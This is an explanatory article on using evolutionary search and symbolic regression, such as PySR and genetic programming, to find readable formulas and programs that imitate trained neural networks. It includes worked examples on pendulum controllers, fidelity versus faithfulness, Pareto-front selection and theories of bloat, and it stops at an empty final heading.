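# Evolutionary search for equations, rules and programs that explain learned behavior

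## Explaining a trained system by searching for a formula or program

Evolutionary search can explain a trained neural network by finding a short equation, set of rules or program that behaves like the network. Training adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the billions, until its outputs suit a task. The final weights determine everything the network does, but a person can learn almost nothing about its behavior by reading them. An evolutionary search generates many candidate expressions, scores each by how well it matches the network, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats. Researchers have applied the method to controllers, trading strategies, parts of language models and records of how people learn.

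### A pendulum controller and its formula

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, worked with a standard test problem, a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The controller must bring the pendulum upright and hold it there. At each of 200 steps it receives the sine and cosine of the angle and the angular velocity, and it outputs a torque. Every step costs points for tilt, speed and effort, so a perfect score is zero. A trained network averaged −149. The researchers then took a sample of states from the network's training and ran PySR, an open-source evolutionary search program, to find short formulas that reproduce the network's torques. One of them, after an adjustment to its constants, reads as follows, with θ for the angle from upright and ω for the angular velocity:

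torque = [1.2 sin θ − cos θ · (42.47 sin θ + 10.59 ω)] / 5.06

This line averaged −165, close to the network's score, and a person can work out what it does. Near the top, cos θ is close to 1, and the torque opposes both the tilt and the motion. When the pendulum hangs down, cos θ is close to −1 and the velocity term changes sign, so the motor pushes in the direction the pendulum is already moving and adds energy to the swing.

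The formula resembles the network less closely than their similar scores suggest. The formula initially found by the search scored about −1061. Cyranka and colleagues raised this to −165 by tuning the constants to improve the score on the task, which did nothing to bring the formula closer to the network. Two controllers can earn similar scores while choosing different torques in the same state. The scores diverged when the simulator used a different numerical scheme to compute the motion at the same time step, with the network averaging −138 and the formula −659. The researchers also proved that under the changed scheme the formula can keep the pendulum in an endless cycle, so that it never settles upright. They found no such stable cycle for the network, although it also performed poorly from rare starting positions.

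### Target, surrogate and search

The target is the system whose behavior someone wants to explain, which in this example is the trained network. A target may also be an agent, a person or an animal. The surrogate, here the formula, is the equation, rule set or program that a researcher offers as a stand-in for the target.

PySR performs symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits given inputs and outputs. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and estimates only its numbers. Symbolic regression, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) defines it, treats both the structure of the expression and its constants as unknown. Given inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, it looks through a space of expressions for the f that minimizes a quantity such as

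Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · complexity(f)

where L measures the error on one example, complexity is a measure of the formula's size, and λ sets the price of size against accuracy.

In most scientific uses, yᵢ is a measurement of the world. When the goal is to explain a network, yᵢ is the network's output, so a good surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes too. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, multiply pairs of three-digit numbers and ran a symbolic regression on its answers. The selected formula was the correct product x₀x₁ plus an extra term, x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀). Tan and colleagues take such terms as a sign of systematic error in the model's arithmetic. The answers clearly deviate from the true product, but it is less clear that the model computes anything like a sine, since a flexible search can also use a sine to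 fit irregular errors.

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs or expressions. The computer keeps a population of candidates, favors those with better scores, and makes new ones by swapping parts between two candidates or changing a part at random. It is one way to do symbolic regression. In *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, Kubalík (2023) notes that genetic programming has historically been the main method for this, and proposes training a neural network to produce the formula instead. Genetic programming can evolve if-then rules and whole programs as well as formulas.

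A search can produce a readable formula that is not a surrogate for any trained network. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) compares two procedures. One evolved formulas to imitate the actions of a trained network. The other ignored that network and scored each formula by how well it performed the task in a learned simulation. On the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the direct search found a single-term rule that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This rule controls the car well, but it doesn't explain any particular network because the search never compared it with one. Imitation did about as well on this problem. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, the imitating formulas performed worse than the directly evolved ones at almost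 every size. The pendulum formula combines the two approaches, with a structure found by imitation and final constants fitted to the task.

### What an explanation may describe

A surrogate may describe the outputs of a whole system. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained networks to hedge stock-index options, that is, to decide each day how much of the index to sell short so that gains on one position offset losses on the other. Zernikov then searched for short corrections to the standard Black-Scholes formula that would reproduce each network's decisions. For the 2016 test year the correction was σ(eᵐ − 2.949), where σ is the volatility that option prices imply and m is the ratio of the index's forward price to the option's exercise price. Around m = 1 the correction is negative, which means that the network hedges less than Black-Scholes prescribes, and the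 reduction grows with volatility. Over nine test years the selected formulas' hedges had an average correlation of 0.995 with the networks' hedges. The formulas also shared the networks' failures, as in 2022, when both the network and its formula did worse than Black-Scholes on the objective the network was trained for. Reproducing these failures makes a formula more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the network. However, the formula only relates the network's inputs to its outputs and does not describe the computation inside it.

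An explanation may instead describe the function that one internal component computes. Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, records a chosen component's inputs and outputs while the network runs and fits a formula to them. The user can then replace the component with the formula and run the rest of the network as before. Tan and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected objects, on simulated particles. In all four systems they tried, including springs and electric charges, they recovered the true force law from the component that computes the message between two particles. Such a formula comes closer to describing the network's mechanism than a formula for the whole network does, but its scope is narrower because it does not explain what the other components do with the message.

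A search can also look for the rule behind a record of choices made by people or animals. Researchers can test a trained network on any input, but they often cannot find out what the people or animals would have done in situations missing from the record. *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data* (2024) trains a network to model records of human learning, then uses symbolic regression to search for an equation that captures what the network has learned. Using the network makes the search easier, but the resulting equation describes the learners only indirectly. If the network models the records inaccurately, even an equation that fits the network perfectly will be wrong about the learners.

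### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the target's on a stated set of inputs. For an agent that picks from a list of actions, the natural measure is a percentage. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which studies simulated creatures controlled by neural networks, measures the percentage of percepts (what the creature senses at a given moment) on which the symbolic policy picks the same action as the network. For numerical outputs, researchers report correlations or average errors.

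The inputs on which agreement is measured matter as much as the agreement score. A surrogate that agrees with its target on typical inputs may disagree on rare ones, and an average does not show how much a small disagreement affects the outcome. For example, Zernikov smoothed the networks' decisions before fitting some of the formulas. This changed the hedge ratio by only 0.006 on average and kept the correlation with the original above 0.997 in every year, but the smoothed version earned a significantly different reward in several of those years.

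An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what produces the target's behavior. Researchers test faithfulness by intervention, which means changing something and checking whether the target responds as the explanation predicts. Suppose a network approves loans based on income alone and grants every application above $40,000. In the bank's records, the applicants above that line happen to be exactly those who have held an account for more than five years. A search over these records could return the rule "approve if the account is more than five years old," which has 100 percent fidelity on the records. If researchers then change an approved applicant's account age from six years to two and keep income the same, the rule gives a refusal but the network still approves, which shows that the rule is not faithful.

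More varied inputs would have exposed that rule, but they cannot settle every case. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time agrees with the formula n(n + 1)/2 for every n, so comparing final answers cannot distinguish them. Stopping the program halfway and finding a partial sum, however, would show that it does not use the formula.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means no error). Since the simulator ran on Newton's laws, those laws would be a very high-fidelity surrogate for the network's predictions. To test whether the network used anything like them, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each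 planet, then ran symbolic regression on the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law of gravitation. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search was not at fault. The result is strong evidence against a Newtonian mechanism, but it does not show what the mechanism is, because the five formulas describe the network after the extra training had altered it.

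Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, followed up by changing how such transformers are trained. They supplied positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 bins per coordinate, as Vafa and colleagues had, and added noise to the training examples. They then varied how much of the past the network could use. Given a long stretch of the orbit, the network fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, much as Kepler did. Given only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force, as a Newtonian account requires. Both kinds of network predict where the planet goes next, so a researcher who fitted an equation to those predictions alone could get the same surrogate for both, and it would be unfaithful to at least one.

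### Asking which parts mattered

Most work on explaining neural networks measures which inputs or internal parts mattered, rather than searching for a formula. Gradient-based interpretability does this with derivatives of the network's output. A large derivative means that a small change in that input or part would change the output a lot. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the pendulum formula. The derivative of torque with respect to velocity is about −2.1 when the pendulum is upright and about +2.1 when it hangs down. Each number correctly shows that velocity matters in that state, but neither contains the rule that connects them, a factor of cos θ. The widely used methods LIME and SHAP have a similar aim but do not require derivatives. Tan and colleagues describe SHAP as assigning importance scores to inputs and LIME as fitting a linear approximation around one point. Importance scores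 can also make the search for a formula much smaller, as in the study of skill acquisition, which used gradients to pick out the few most important inputs and then searched for an equation in only those inputs.

### Origins

Automated equation discovery began before researchers used evolution for it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a project by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues, who published a book on it in 1987. BACON rediscovered scientific laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant across measurements. Several researchers evolved small programs during the 1980s, and John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992) turned the practice into a field.

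Unlike those two lines of work, rule extraction in the 1990s took neural networks as its subject. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, queried a trained network and built a decision tree from its outputs. Craven and Shavlik judged the tree by its fidelity to the network as well as its accuracy on the data. TREPAN grew its tree branch by branch rather than by evolution, but symbolic regression on networks today uses the same basic method of fitting a readable model to a network's outputs.

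In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson brought evolved equations to wide attention by recovering conservation laws directly from motion-tracking data of pendulums and other swinging devices. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues instead fitted equations to the components of trained graph networks, recovering known force laws and finding a new formula for the density of dark matter. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, generates variations by having a language model write new candidate programs. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which fits formulas to agents that choose settings for solving systems of polynomial equations, notes a current surge in using symbolic equations to make learned policies readable.

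## How the evolutionary search works

PySR, the program that found the pendulum formula, keeps several populations of candidate formulas and improves them by repeated selection and variation. Before the search starts, a researcher has to collect inputs and outputs from the target and decide what the formulas may contain. The default settings given below come from PySR's *API Reference*. Defaults can change between versions, and an early test release of version 2 came out in May 2026 (Cranmer, Ashok and colleagues, 2026, *MilesCranmer/PySR*).

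This section uses an invented target, a controller with one input, x, and one output, so that readers can follow the steps and check every number by hand.

### Collecting data and choosing primitives

The researcher first queries the target, which means feeding it inputs and recording what comes out. The example controller gives these four results:

| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

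A researcher can test a whole controller on any input, but a component inside a network normally receives its inputs from earlier layers. If a component has several outputs, Tan and colleagues' software fits a separate formula to each. Large samples slow the search because the program has to evaluate hundreds of thousands of formulas on them. PySR's developer usually takes a random sample of about 1,000 points from a large dataset, according to the software's *Tuning and Workflow Tips*.

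The researcher next chooses the primitive set. PySR allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by default, and the researcher must add any other functions, such as sine or the exponential. In the example, the researcher allows only addition, multiplication, the variable x and numerical constants.

PySR stores each formula as a tree. In tree-based genetic programming, as *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) describes it, the leaves hold input variables or constants and the internal nodes hold functions. The computer evaluates a formula by starting at the leaves and working up to the top node. These are the trees for x, x·x and x·x + x:

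```
 x            *              +
             / \            / \
            x   x          *   x
                          / \
                         x   x

1 node      3 nodes       5 nodes
```

Unless the researcher sets other weights, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes.

### Scoring the candidates

PySR fills its populations with random formulas. The default is 31 populations of 27 formulas each, or 837 in total. It then computes a loss for every formula f, normally the mean squared error over the N recorded points:

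loss(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The formula x predicts −1, 0, 1 and 2. These predictions miss the controller's outputs by 1.1, 0, 0.9 and 4.1, so the loss, which is the mean of the squared errors, is 4.7075. The formula x·x has a loss of 1.5075. The formula x·x + x predicts 0, 0, 2 and 6. The second prediction is exact and the other three are off by 0.1, so the loss is 0.0075.

The fitness used for selection can also include the size penalty, λ, but in PySR this defaults to zero. Instead, PySR tracks how common each size is and adjusts selection accordingly, so that the search keeps exploring formulas of every size.

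### Selecting and varying

To choose a parent, PySR holds a tournament among 15 formulas drawn at random from one population. It ranks them and picks the best with a probability of 98.2 percent. Otherwise it moves down the ranking, so the second-best formula has a chance of about 1.8 percent. Tan and colleagues describe tournaments that usually have only two entrants. A poor formula can easily win such a tournament because its one opponent happens to be worse, but it will rarely beat fourteen. Large tournaments therefore improve the population faster, at the risk of losing unusual formulas that might have become good after a few more changes.

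PySR copies the winner and alters the copy, which then replaces the oldest formula in the population. Suppose the winner is x·x. One possible mutation adds a plus sign at the top of the tree, with a new leaf x beside the old formula:

```
 before              after

   *                   +
  / \                 / \
 x   x               *   x
                    / \
                   x   x

loss 1.5075        loss 0.0075
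```

The program makes such changes at random, and most do not help. The most common type in PySR is a rotation, which rearranges two neighboring operators. For example, rotating x·x + x can produce x·(x + x), which equals 2x² and has a loss of 1.8075. PySR's default settings give rotations about half of the total mutation weight, node additions 29 percent and node deletions 10 percent. Other mutations replace an operator, change a constant slightly or, very rarely, discard the formula and generate a new one.

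Crossover combines two parents by swapping a branch of one with a branch of the other. Here the parents are 3 + x and (x·x)·2, and brackets mark the branches that change places:

```
 parents                      offspring

    +             *              +            *
   / \           / \            / \          / \
 [3]  x        [*]  2          *   x        3   2
               / \            / \
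              x   x          x   x

 4.5575       1.8075         0.0075      21.9075   (loss)
```

One of the offspring is much better than either parent, while the other is the number 6. Crossover can combine useful parts that evolved separately, but PySR uses it much less than mutation. By default, crossover accounts for only about 2.6 percent of operations.

### Fitting the constants

Random changes are a slow way to find good constants, and a bad constant can hide a good structure. Take the candidate x·(x + c) with c = −2. Its loss is 13.5075, almost three times the loss of x alone, so it would probably lose its next tournament. As a function of c, however, the loss is

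L(c) = 1.5c² − 3c + 1.5075

which is smallest at c = 1. With that value the formula becomes x·(x + 1), another way of writing x·x + x, and its loss falls to 0.0075.

PySR finds such values with BFGS, a standard numerical method named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) gives the update for a list of constants θ as

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − Hₖ ∇L(θₖ)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Hₖ approximates the inverse of its matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the gradient at c = −2 is −9 and the second derivative is 3. Using the exact inverse, 1/3, a single step moves c from −2 to −2 + 9/3 = 1. BFGS has to estimate the second derivatives as it goes, so it may need several steps, and PySR allows eight by default. This stage uses derivatives of the candidate formula, so the method still treats the target as a black box.

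dos Reis, Caminha and Penna (2024), in *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes*, tested how much this stage matters. They ran a simple genetic programming system on ten one-variable problems, changing only the method that fitted the constants. Without any fitting, the search did not converge on a single problem. On easy problems every fitting method worked, and on harder ones no method was best throughout. *Genetic Programming Based Symbolic Regression for Analytical Solutions to Differential Equations* (2023) found a clearer difference in its own setting. There, BFGS and the related Levenberg–Marquardt method were the only two that frequently found the best constants, and they ran about ten times faster than the others. Both can still stop at values that are better than their neighbors but not the best overall. PySR reduces this risk by restarting the fit from different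 initial values, twice by default.

### Simplifying and migrating

After a round of evolution, PySR may rewrite formulas in a shorter equivalent form. For example, it can turn x + x + x, which has five nodes, into 3·x, which has three. PySR applies only a few simple rules of algebra, so the same function can remain in a population in several forms.

The populations evolve separately for a while, so they can develop different kinds of formula. At the end of each iteration, some formulas migrate, most of them from PySR's "hall of fame," a list of the best formula found so far at each complexity. By default, formulas from this list replace about 6 percent of a population, or one or two formulas out of 27. Direct exchange between populations is much rarer. More migration would spread a good discovery faster but would also make the populations alike sooner.

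The cycle then repeats, and nothing in the method indicates when to stop. PySR's developer notes in its tuning advice that a search can appear to settle and then find a new family of formulas. For final runs, the developer often lets the program work for up to a week, stopping early if the formulas look satisfactory.

### Choosing from the Pareto front

The search returns a list of formulas. From the hall of fame, the researcher can identify the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if every more accurate candidate is more complex and every simpler candidate is less accurate. Suppose the search on the example controller has found the three formulas above and a nine-node formula with a loss of 0.006. All four are on the front because each larger formula has a lower loss.

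To choose among them, PySR compares each formula j with the next smaller one on the front:

scoreⱼ = −ln(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

The numerator measures the proportional drop in loss, and the denominator is the number of nodes added. For x·x + x, the loss falls from 1.5075 to 0.0075, a factor of 201. The natural logarithm of 201 is about 5.30, and dividing by the two added nodes gives 2.65.

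| Formula | Nodes | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 4.7075 | – |
| x·x | 3 | 1.5075 | 0.57 |
| x·x + x | 5 | 0.0075 | 2.65 |
| nine-node formula | 9 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

The nine-node formula is the most accurate, but its four extra nodes reduce the loss by only a fifth. PySR's default rule selects x·x + x. It first removes every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest, here 0.009, and then picks the one with the highest score among the rest.

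This choice depends on what else the search has found. The seven-node formula x·(1.055x + 0.927) has a loss of about 0.0020. If the search found it, the nine-node formula would drop off the front because it is larger and less accurate. The new formula would score only 0.65, compared with 2.65 for x·x + x, but the loss cutoff would fall to about 0.0031, so PySR would remove x·x + x before comparing scores. The default rule would then select the seven-node formula, while the setting that considers only the score would keep the five-node one. The longer formula reproduces more of the controller's departures from x² + x, but someone who wants the general pattern may prefer the shorter one.

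The choice is much easier when the data follow an exact formula. An introductory example in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* uses artificial data with five inputs, generated from 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The loss is 3.44 for x₀·x₀, 0.25 at eight nodes and zero at ten, where the search recovers the generating formula, slightly rearranged. A trained network seldom computes a short formula exactly, so its Pareto front will often lack such an obvious choice.

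### Other ways to encode a candidate

A tree has no way to refer back to a result it has already computed. To express x⁴ with multiplication alone, it needs four leaves and three operators, even though a person would square x and then square the result. Cartesian genetic programming, which grew out of work on evolving digital circuits, allows this kind of reuse. It represents a program as a numbered list of nodes, each with a function and the addresses of its inputs. With x at address 0, the example formula could look like this:

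```
node 1:  multiply (0, 0)
node 2:  add      (1, 0)
node 3:  multiply (2, 2)
output:  node 2
```

Any node can use the result of an earlier one, so x⁴ takes two function nodes. The structure also suits targets with several outputs, because the outputs can share intermediate results. Its usual form can't represent loops or programs that need more nodes than the list provides.

Node 3 is inactive because the output does not depend on it. The computer skips inactive nodes when it evaluates the program (*CGP++*, 2024). These nodes are still useful to the search because mutations can change them without affecting the program's behavior. *Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design* (2020) calls this neutral mutation. A later mutation may connect a changed node to the output, so that several accumulated changes take effect at once.

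Searches of this kind normally keep one parent and create a few mutated copies of it. They usually don't use crossover, because researchers had repeatedly reported that it made the results worse. In *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025) suggest that this is partly because of how crossover cuts the list. When they prevented it from splitting a node's function from its inputs, the search improved on symbolic regression benchmarks.

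Grammar-based encodings restrict candidates to forms that the researcher has written down in advance. In grammatical evolution, each candidate is a list of integers, and each integer selects a rule for expanding the formula. Suppose an expression E may become x (rule 0), E + E (rule 1) or E · E (rule 2), and the computer always expands the leftmost E. The list 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 then gives:

E → E + E → E · E + E → x · E + E → x · x + E → x · x + x

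A grammar can describe if-then rules or a programming language as easily as arithmetic. It can also exclude expressions that make no sense, such as the sum of an angle and a velocity. The drawback is that a small change to the list of integers can change the result a lot. If the second integer changes from 2 to 0, the formula becomes x + x and the last two integers are no longer used.

There is little evidence on which encoding works best for a given kind of target. Kalkreuth, Anastacio and colleagues (2025) point out in *TinyverseGP* that existing benchmarks do not compare the encodings, and they offer a common framework for comparing them.

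### Choices that shape the answer in advance

The researcher's choices before the search begins, starting with which inputs to sample, determine much of the result. The formula 0.05x³ + x² + 0.85x passes exactly through all four of the example's points. It has 11 nodes, and a long enough search could find it. PySR would then select it over x·x + x, because its loss of zero would give it an infinite score. The two formulas never differ by more than 0.1 on the sampled inputs, but at x = 10 the cubic gives 158.5 and x·x + x gives 110. Querying the controller at x = 10 would show which is closer. In practice, a researcher needs many more points than the formula has adjustable constants, and the points should cover the situations in which people will rely on the explanation.

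The primitive set limits what the search can express. Without multiplication, the best formula for the example is x + x + 1.025, with a loss of 1.16. A reader would conclude from this formula that the controller responds in proportion to its input, apart from a fixed offset. The large loss shows that something is missing, but not what.

Primitives also determine which formulas count as simple. *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) proves that one operation, exp(x) − ln(y), can produce every function on a scientific calculator when combined with the constant 1. With only this operation and the constant, the shortest known expression for x·y has 17 symbols and the one for x + y has 19, compared with three each in ordinary notation. A complexity score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the primitive set. PySR's developer advises using as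 few operators as possible and avoiding redundant ones, but a set can be too small for the resulting formulas to be readable.

Another setting is the loss. When the search scores the formula x, the point at x = 2 contributes 89 percent of the total squared error but 67 percent of the total absolute error. Squared error therefore pushes the search harder to reduce a few large discrepancies. Absolute error gives them less weight, which helps when the outliers are measurement noise. For a trained controller, however, a rare and extreme response may be exactly what a safety reviewer wants the formula to capture.

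Finally, the researcher can assign weights to the operators. If every node has a weight of 1, sin(x) is simpler than x·x because it has two nodes rather than three. Tan and colleagues' software gives sine a weight of 3 by default, which raises the total for sin(x) to 4 and makes x·x the simpler expression. PySR also lets the researcher cap the total size or forbid particular combinations, such as a sine inside another sine. These settings build in assumptions about what a good explanation looks like. That is reasonable when the assumptions come from knowledge of the target, but the resulting formula is then not independent evidence for them.

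### Why extra inputs are expensive

The number of possible formulas grows quickly with the number of inputs. A tree with n leaves and only two-input operators has n − 1 operators. If there are k operators and m inputs to choose from, and no constants, the number of different trees is

Cₙ₋₁ · kⁿ⁻¹ · mⁿ

where Cₙ₋₁, a Catalan number, counts the possible tree shapes. A nine-node tree has five leaves and 14 possible shapes. With addition and multiplication, there are 224 such trees for one input and 22.4 million for ten. Many of them are equivalent, but the search does not know this in advance. Formulas that use more inputs also need more leaves, so n tends to rise along with m. This is why *GESR* (2026), which proposes a guided form of genetic programming, describes the growth as typically exponential.

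No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula quickly in every case. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that an algorithm that always found it in time polynomial in the size of the problem could also be used to solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no polynomial-time algorithm. Evolutionary search finds good formulas in a practical amount of time but does not guarantee finding the best one.

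Extra inputs can make the results worse even if they contain useful information. *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) searched for formulas that classify astronomical objects. With redshift as the only input, the formulas achieved an agreement score above 0.86, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers added five measurements of brightness and color, two search programs, one of them based on genetic programming, performed far worse despite larger search budgets. The larger search space still contained every formula that uses redshift alone, so good formulas existed and the programs probably failed to find them.

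Gradient descent also struggles to find the correct formula as trees get deeper. Odrzywołek built trees from the single universal operation and trained them like neural networks. From random starting values, every run recovered the correct formula for trees two levels deep, but only about a quarter did at three or four levels and fewer than 1 percent at five. None of 448 runs succeeded at six levels, and a simple product needs eight. When training started close to the right answer, it succeeded every time, even at six levels. The hard part is finding the right region of the space, which also takes most of the effort in an evolutionary search.

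Researchers can reduce the computation needed by removing inputs before the search. In an example from PySR's documentation, only two of 30 inputs affect the output. A quick preliminary model selects five inputs, including those two, which cuts the number of possible nine-node trees by a factor of 7,776. However, the formula can never include an input wrongly removed at this stage, and PySR's developer reports not finding this option very useful in practice.

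Another approach is to divide the target into parts. If a network applies one function to each pair of particles and a second to the sum of the results, a search over the whole network has to find both together. With 1,000 candidates for each, there are a million combinations. Tan and colleagues fit the two components separately, which leaves only 2,000 candidates. This works when the network's design keeps the functions apart. If training has spread one function over several components, each component may contain only a fragment that no short formula describes.

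## Why evolved expressions grow, and how size is controlled

An evolutionary search that runs long enough tends to produce larger and larger candidates, even after their scores stop improving. Researchers call growth in size without a matching gain in fitness "bloat". Bloated candidates take longer to evaluate, which slows the search. They are also hard to read, which matters more when the aim is to explain a trained system to a person.

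### Dead code and fitted noise

The formula x·x + x from the controller example has five nodes and a loss of 0.0075. If the primitive set also includes subtraction, the search can turn it into

x·x + x + (x − x)·x

The formula now has 11 nodes but the same loss, because the added part equals zero for every x. A few rules of algebra are enough to remove that part.

The cubic 0.05x³ + x² + 0.85x also has 11 nodes, but its loss on the four recorded points is zero. Suppose the controller computes x² + x and random recording errors produced the deviations of 0.1. The cubic's extra nodes then fit only noise, and at x = 3 the formula gives 12.9 where the controller gives 12. Simplification can't remove these nodes, because they change the output. They also improved the score on the recorded points, so by the strict definition they are not bloat. Researchers usually call this problem overfitting,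 and they detect it by testing the formula on inputs that the search did not use.

The line is harder to draw with a trained network. A network usually returns the same output for the same input, so its small departures from a simple formula are real behavior rather than noise.

Some code doesn't change the output for any recorded input but could change it for others. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives the example of code behind a condition that is never true. In the controller example, the search might add "if x > 5 then 7, otherwise 0." This doesn't change the loss, because the largest recorded input is 2, but algebraic simplification would not remove it. A reader would conclude that the controller's output jumps by 7 above x = 5, although nobody has tested the controller there.

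### Three theories of growth

In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average size of the expressions in a population often stayed level for some generations and then grew quickly. They have proposed several explanations.

One explanation is that inactive code protects a candidate's offspring from harmful changes. Crossover and mutation usually make a good formula worse, but changes inside T don't affect the value of (x − x)·T, which is always zero. If T has 90 nodes, the formula x·x + x + (x − x)·T has 100, so a crossover that replaces a randomly chosen branch will leave the output unchanged at least 90 percent of the time. Crossover damages the offspring of the equivalent five-node formula, x·x + x, far more often, so after several generations many of the surviving copies may carry a large T. In 1998, Terence Soule and James Foster proposed a related mechanism, in which inactive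 branches tend to be small, so the branch that replaces one is larger on average, and the offspring grows while keeping its parent's fitness.

Another explanation, which does not depend on protection, is that there are more long ways than short ways to write the same formula. With addition, subtraction, multiplication and the variable x, there are two five-node trees for x² + x, which are x·x + x and x + x·x. There are at least 20 nine-node trees, because any branch E can become E + (x − x) or E − (x − x). Once a search has stopped finding better formulas, most of the new candidates that survive are as good as the old ones. More of the equally good formulas are long than short, so the candidates tend to grow. *Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) makes this argument and tests it on a standard problem in which an evolved program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. It compares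 runs with and without selection by fitness and concludes that selection causes the growth.

The third theory, crossover bias, starts from the fact that swapping branches does not change the average size of a population. In the earlier crossover example, parents with three and five nodes produced the five-node formula x·x + x and the three-node constant 3·2. Selection would discard the constant and keep the formula, raising the average from four nodes to five. Repeated crossover produces many very small programs, which are useless on most problems, so selection keeps raising the average. Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, acknowledge two weaknesses in the theory. It assumes a population large enough to contain programs of every relevant size and does not explain what it means for short programs to be unfit.

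The ant experiment shows that variation alone does not produce the growth, but it does not distinguish among the three theories, since selection plays a part in all of them. Searches without crossover provide better evidence. Langdon and Poli extended their study to mutation, and *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves bounds on how long mutation-based searches take on two simple test problems when nothing controls size. Earlier proofs had to assume a limit on the growth. Crossover bias cannot explain growth in such searches, and it can explain little of the growth in PySR, where crossover is rare by default. PySR's default mutations add nodes almost three times as often as they delete them, which increases size more directly.

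### Setting a size penalty from the population

Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived an equation for the average size μ of a population after one generation of selection and crossover:

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t)

The sum runs over all sizes ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a parent of that size. The equation holds when crossover treats both parents alike. If Φ(ℓ, t) is the share of the population that has size ℓ, the expected change in the average is

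E[μ(t+1)] − μ(t) = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

The average can therefore rise only if selection favors larger candidates. Suppose selection picks each candidate with a probability proportional to its fitness f, where higher is better. Then p(ℓ, t) = Φ(ℓ, t) · f(ℓ) / f̄, where f(ℓ) is the mean fitness at size ℓ and f̄ the mean fitness of the whole population. Substituting this gives

E[μ(t+1)] − μ(t) = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

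Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, point out that this is a form of Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of a trait. They use it to set the parsimony pressure, which is a charge for size. If the search subtracts c · ℓ from each candidate's fitness, the covariance becomes Cov(ℓ, f) − c · Var(ℓ). The expected change in size is then zero when

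c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

Suppose a population of four formulas has an average size of 5, and fitness is 1/(1 + loss). Without a size penalty, the expected average size in the next generation is 6.74. The covariance of size and fitness is 1.114 and the variance of size is 14, so the penalty per unit of size, c, is 1.114/14, or about 0.08. With this penalty, the expected average size stays at 5.

| Formula | Nodes | Fitness | Chance of selection, no penalty | Chance with penalty |
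|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.175 | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| x·x | 3 | 0.399 | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| x·x + x | 5 | 0.993 | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| x·x + x + (x − x)·x | 11 | 0.993 | 38.8% | 12.1% |

The penalty greatly reduces the chance of selecting the bloated formula, but it also makes the two poor formulas slightly more likely to become parents. It is also a drawback early in a run, when the small random formulas in the population have to grow to fit the target at all. Poli and McPhee therefore let the researcher choose an average size that changes over time, and in their experiments the actual average followed it closely. In one demonstration on a Boolean problem, the chosen size rose and fell between 100 and 200 nodes.

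A search can still fit noise when the average size is held steady. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) addresses this by comparing candidates' fitness on the training data with their fitness on separate validation data. When the two are no longer correlated, the program reduces the population's average size. Otherwise, it allows growth. This method reduced overfitting on two real datasets.

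### Limits, fixed penalties and tournaments

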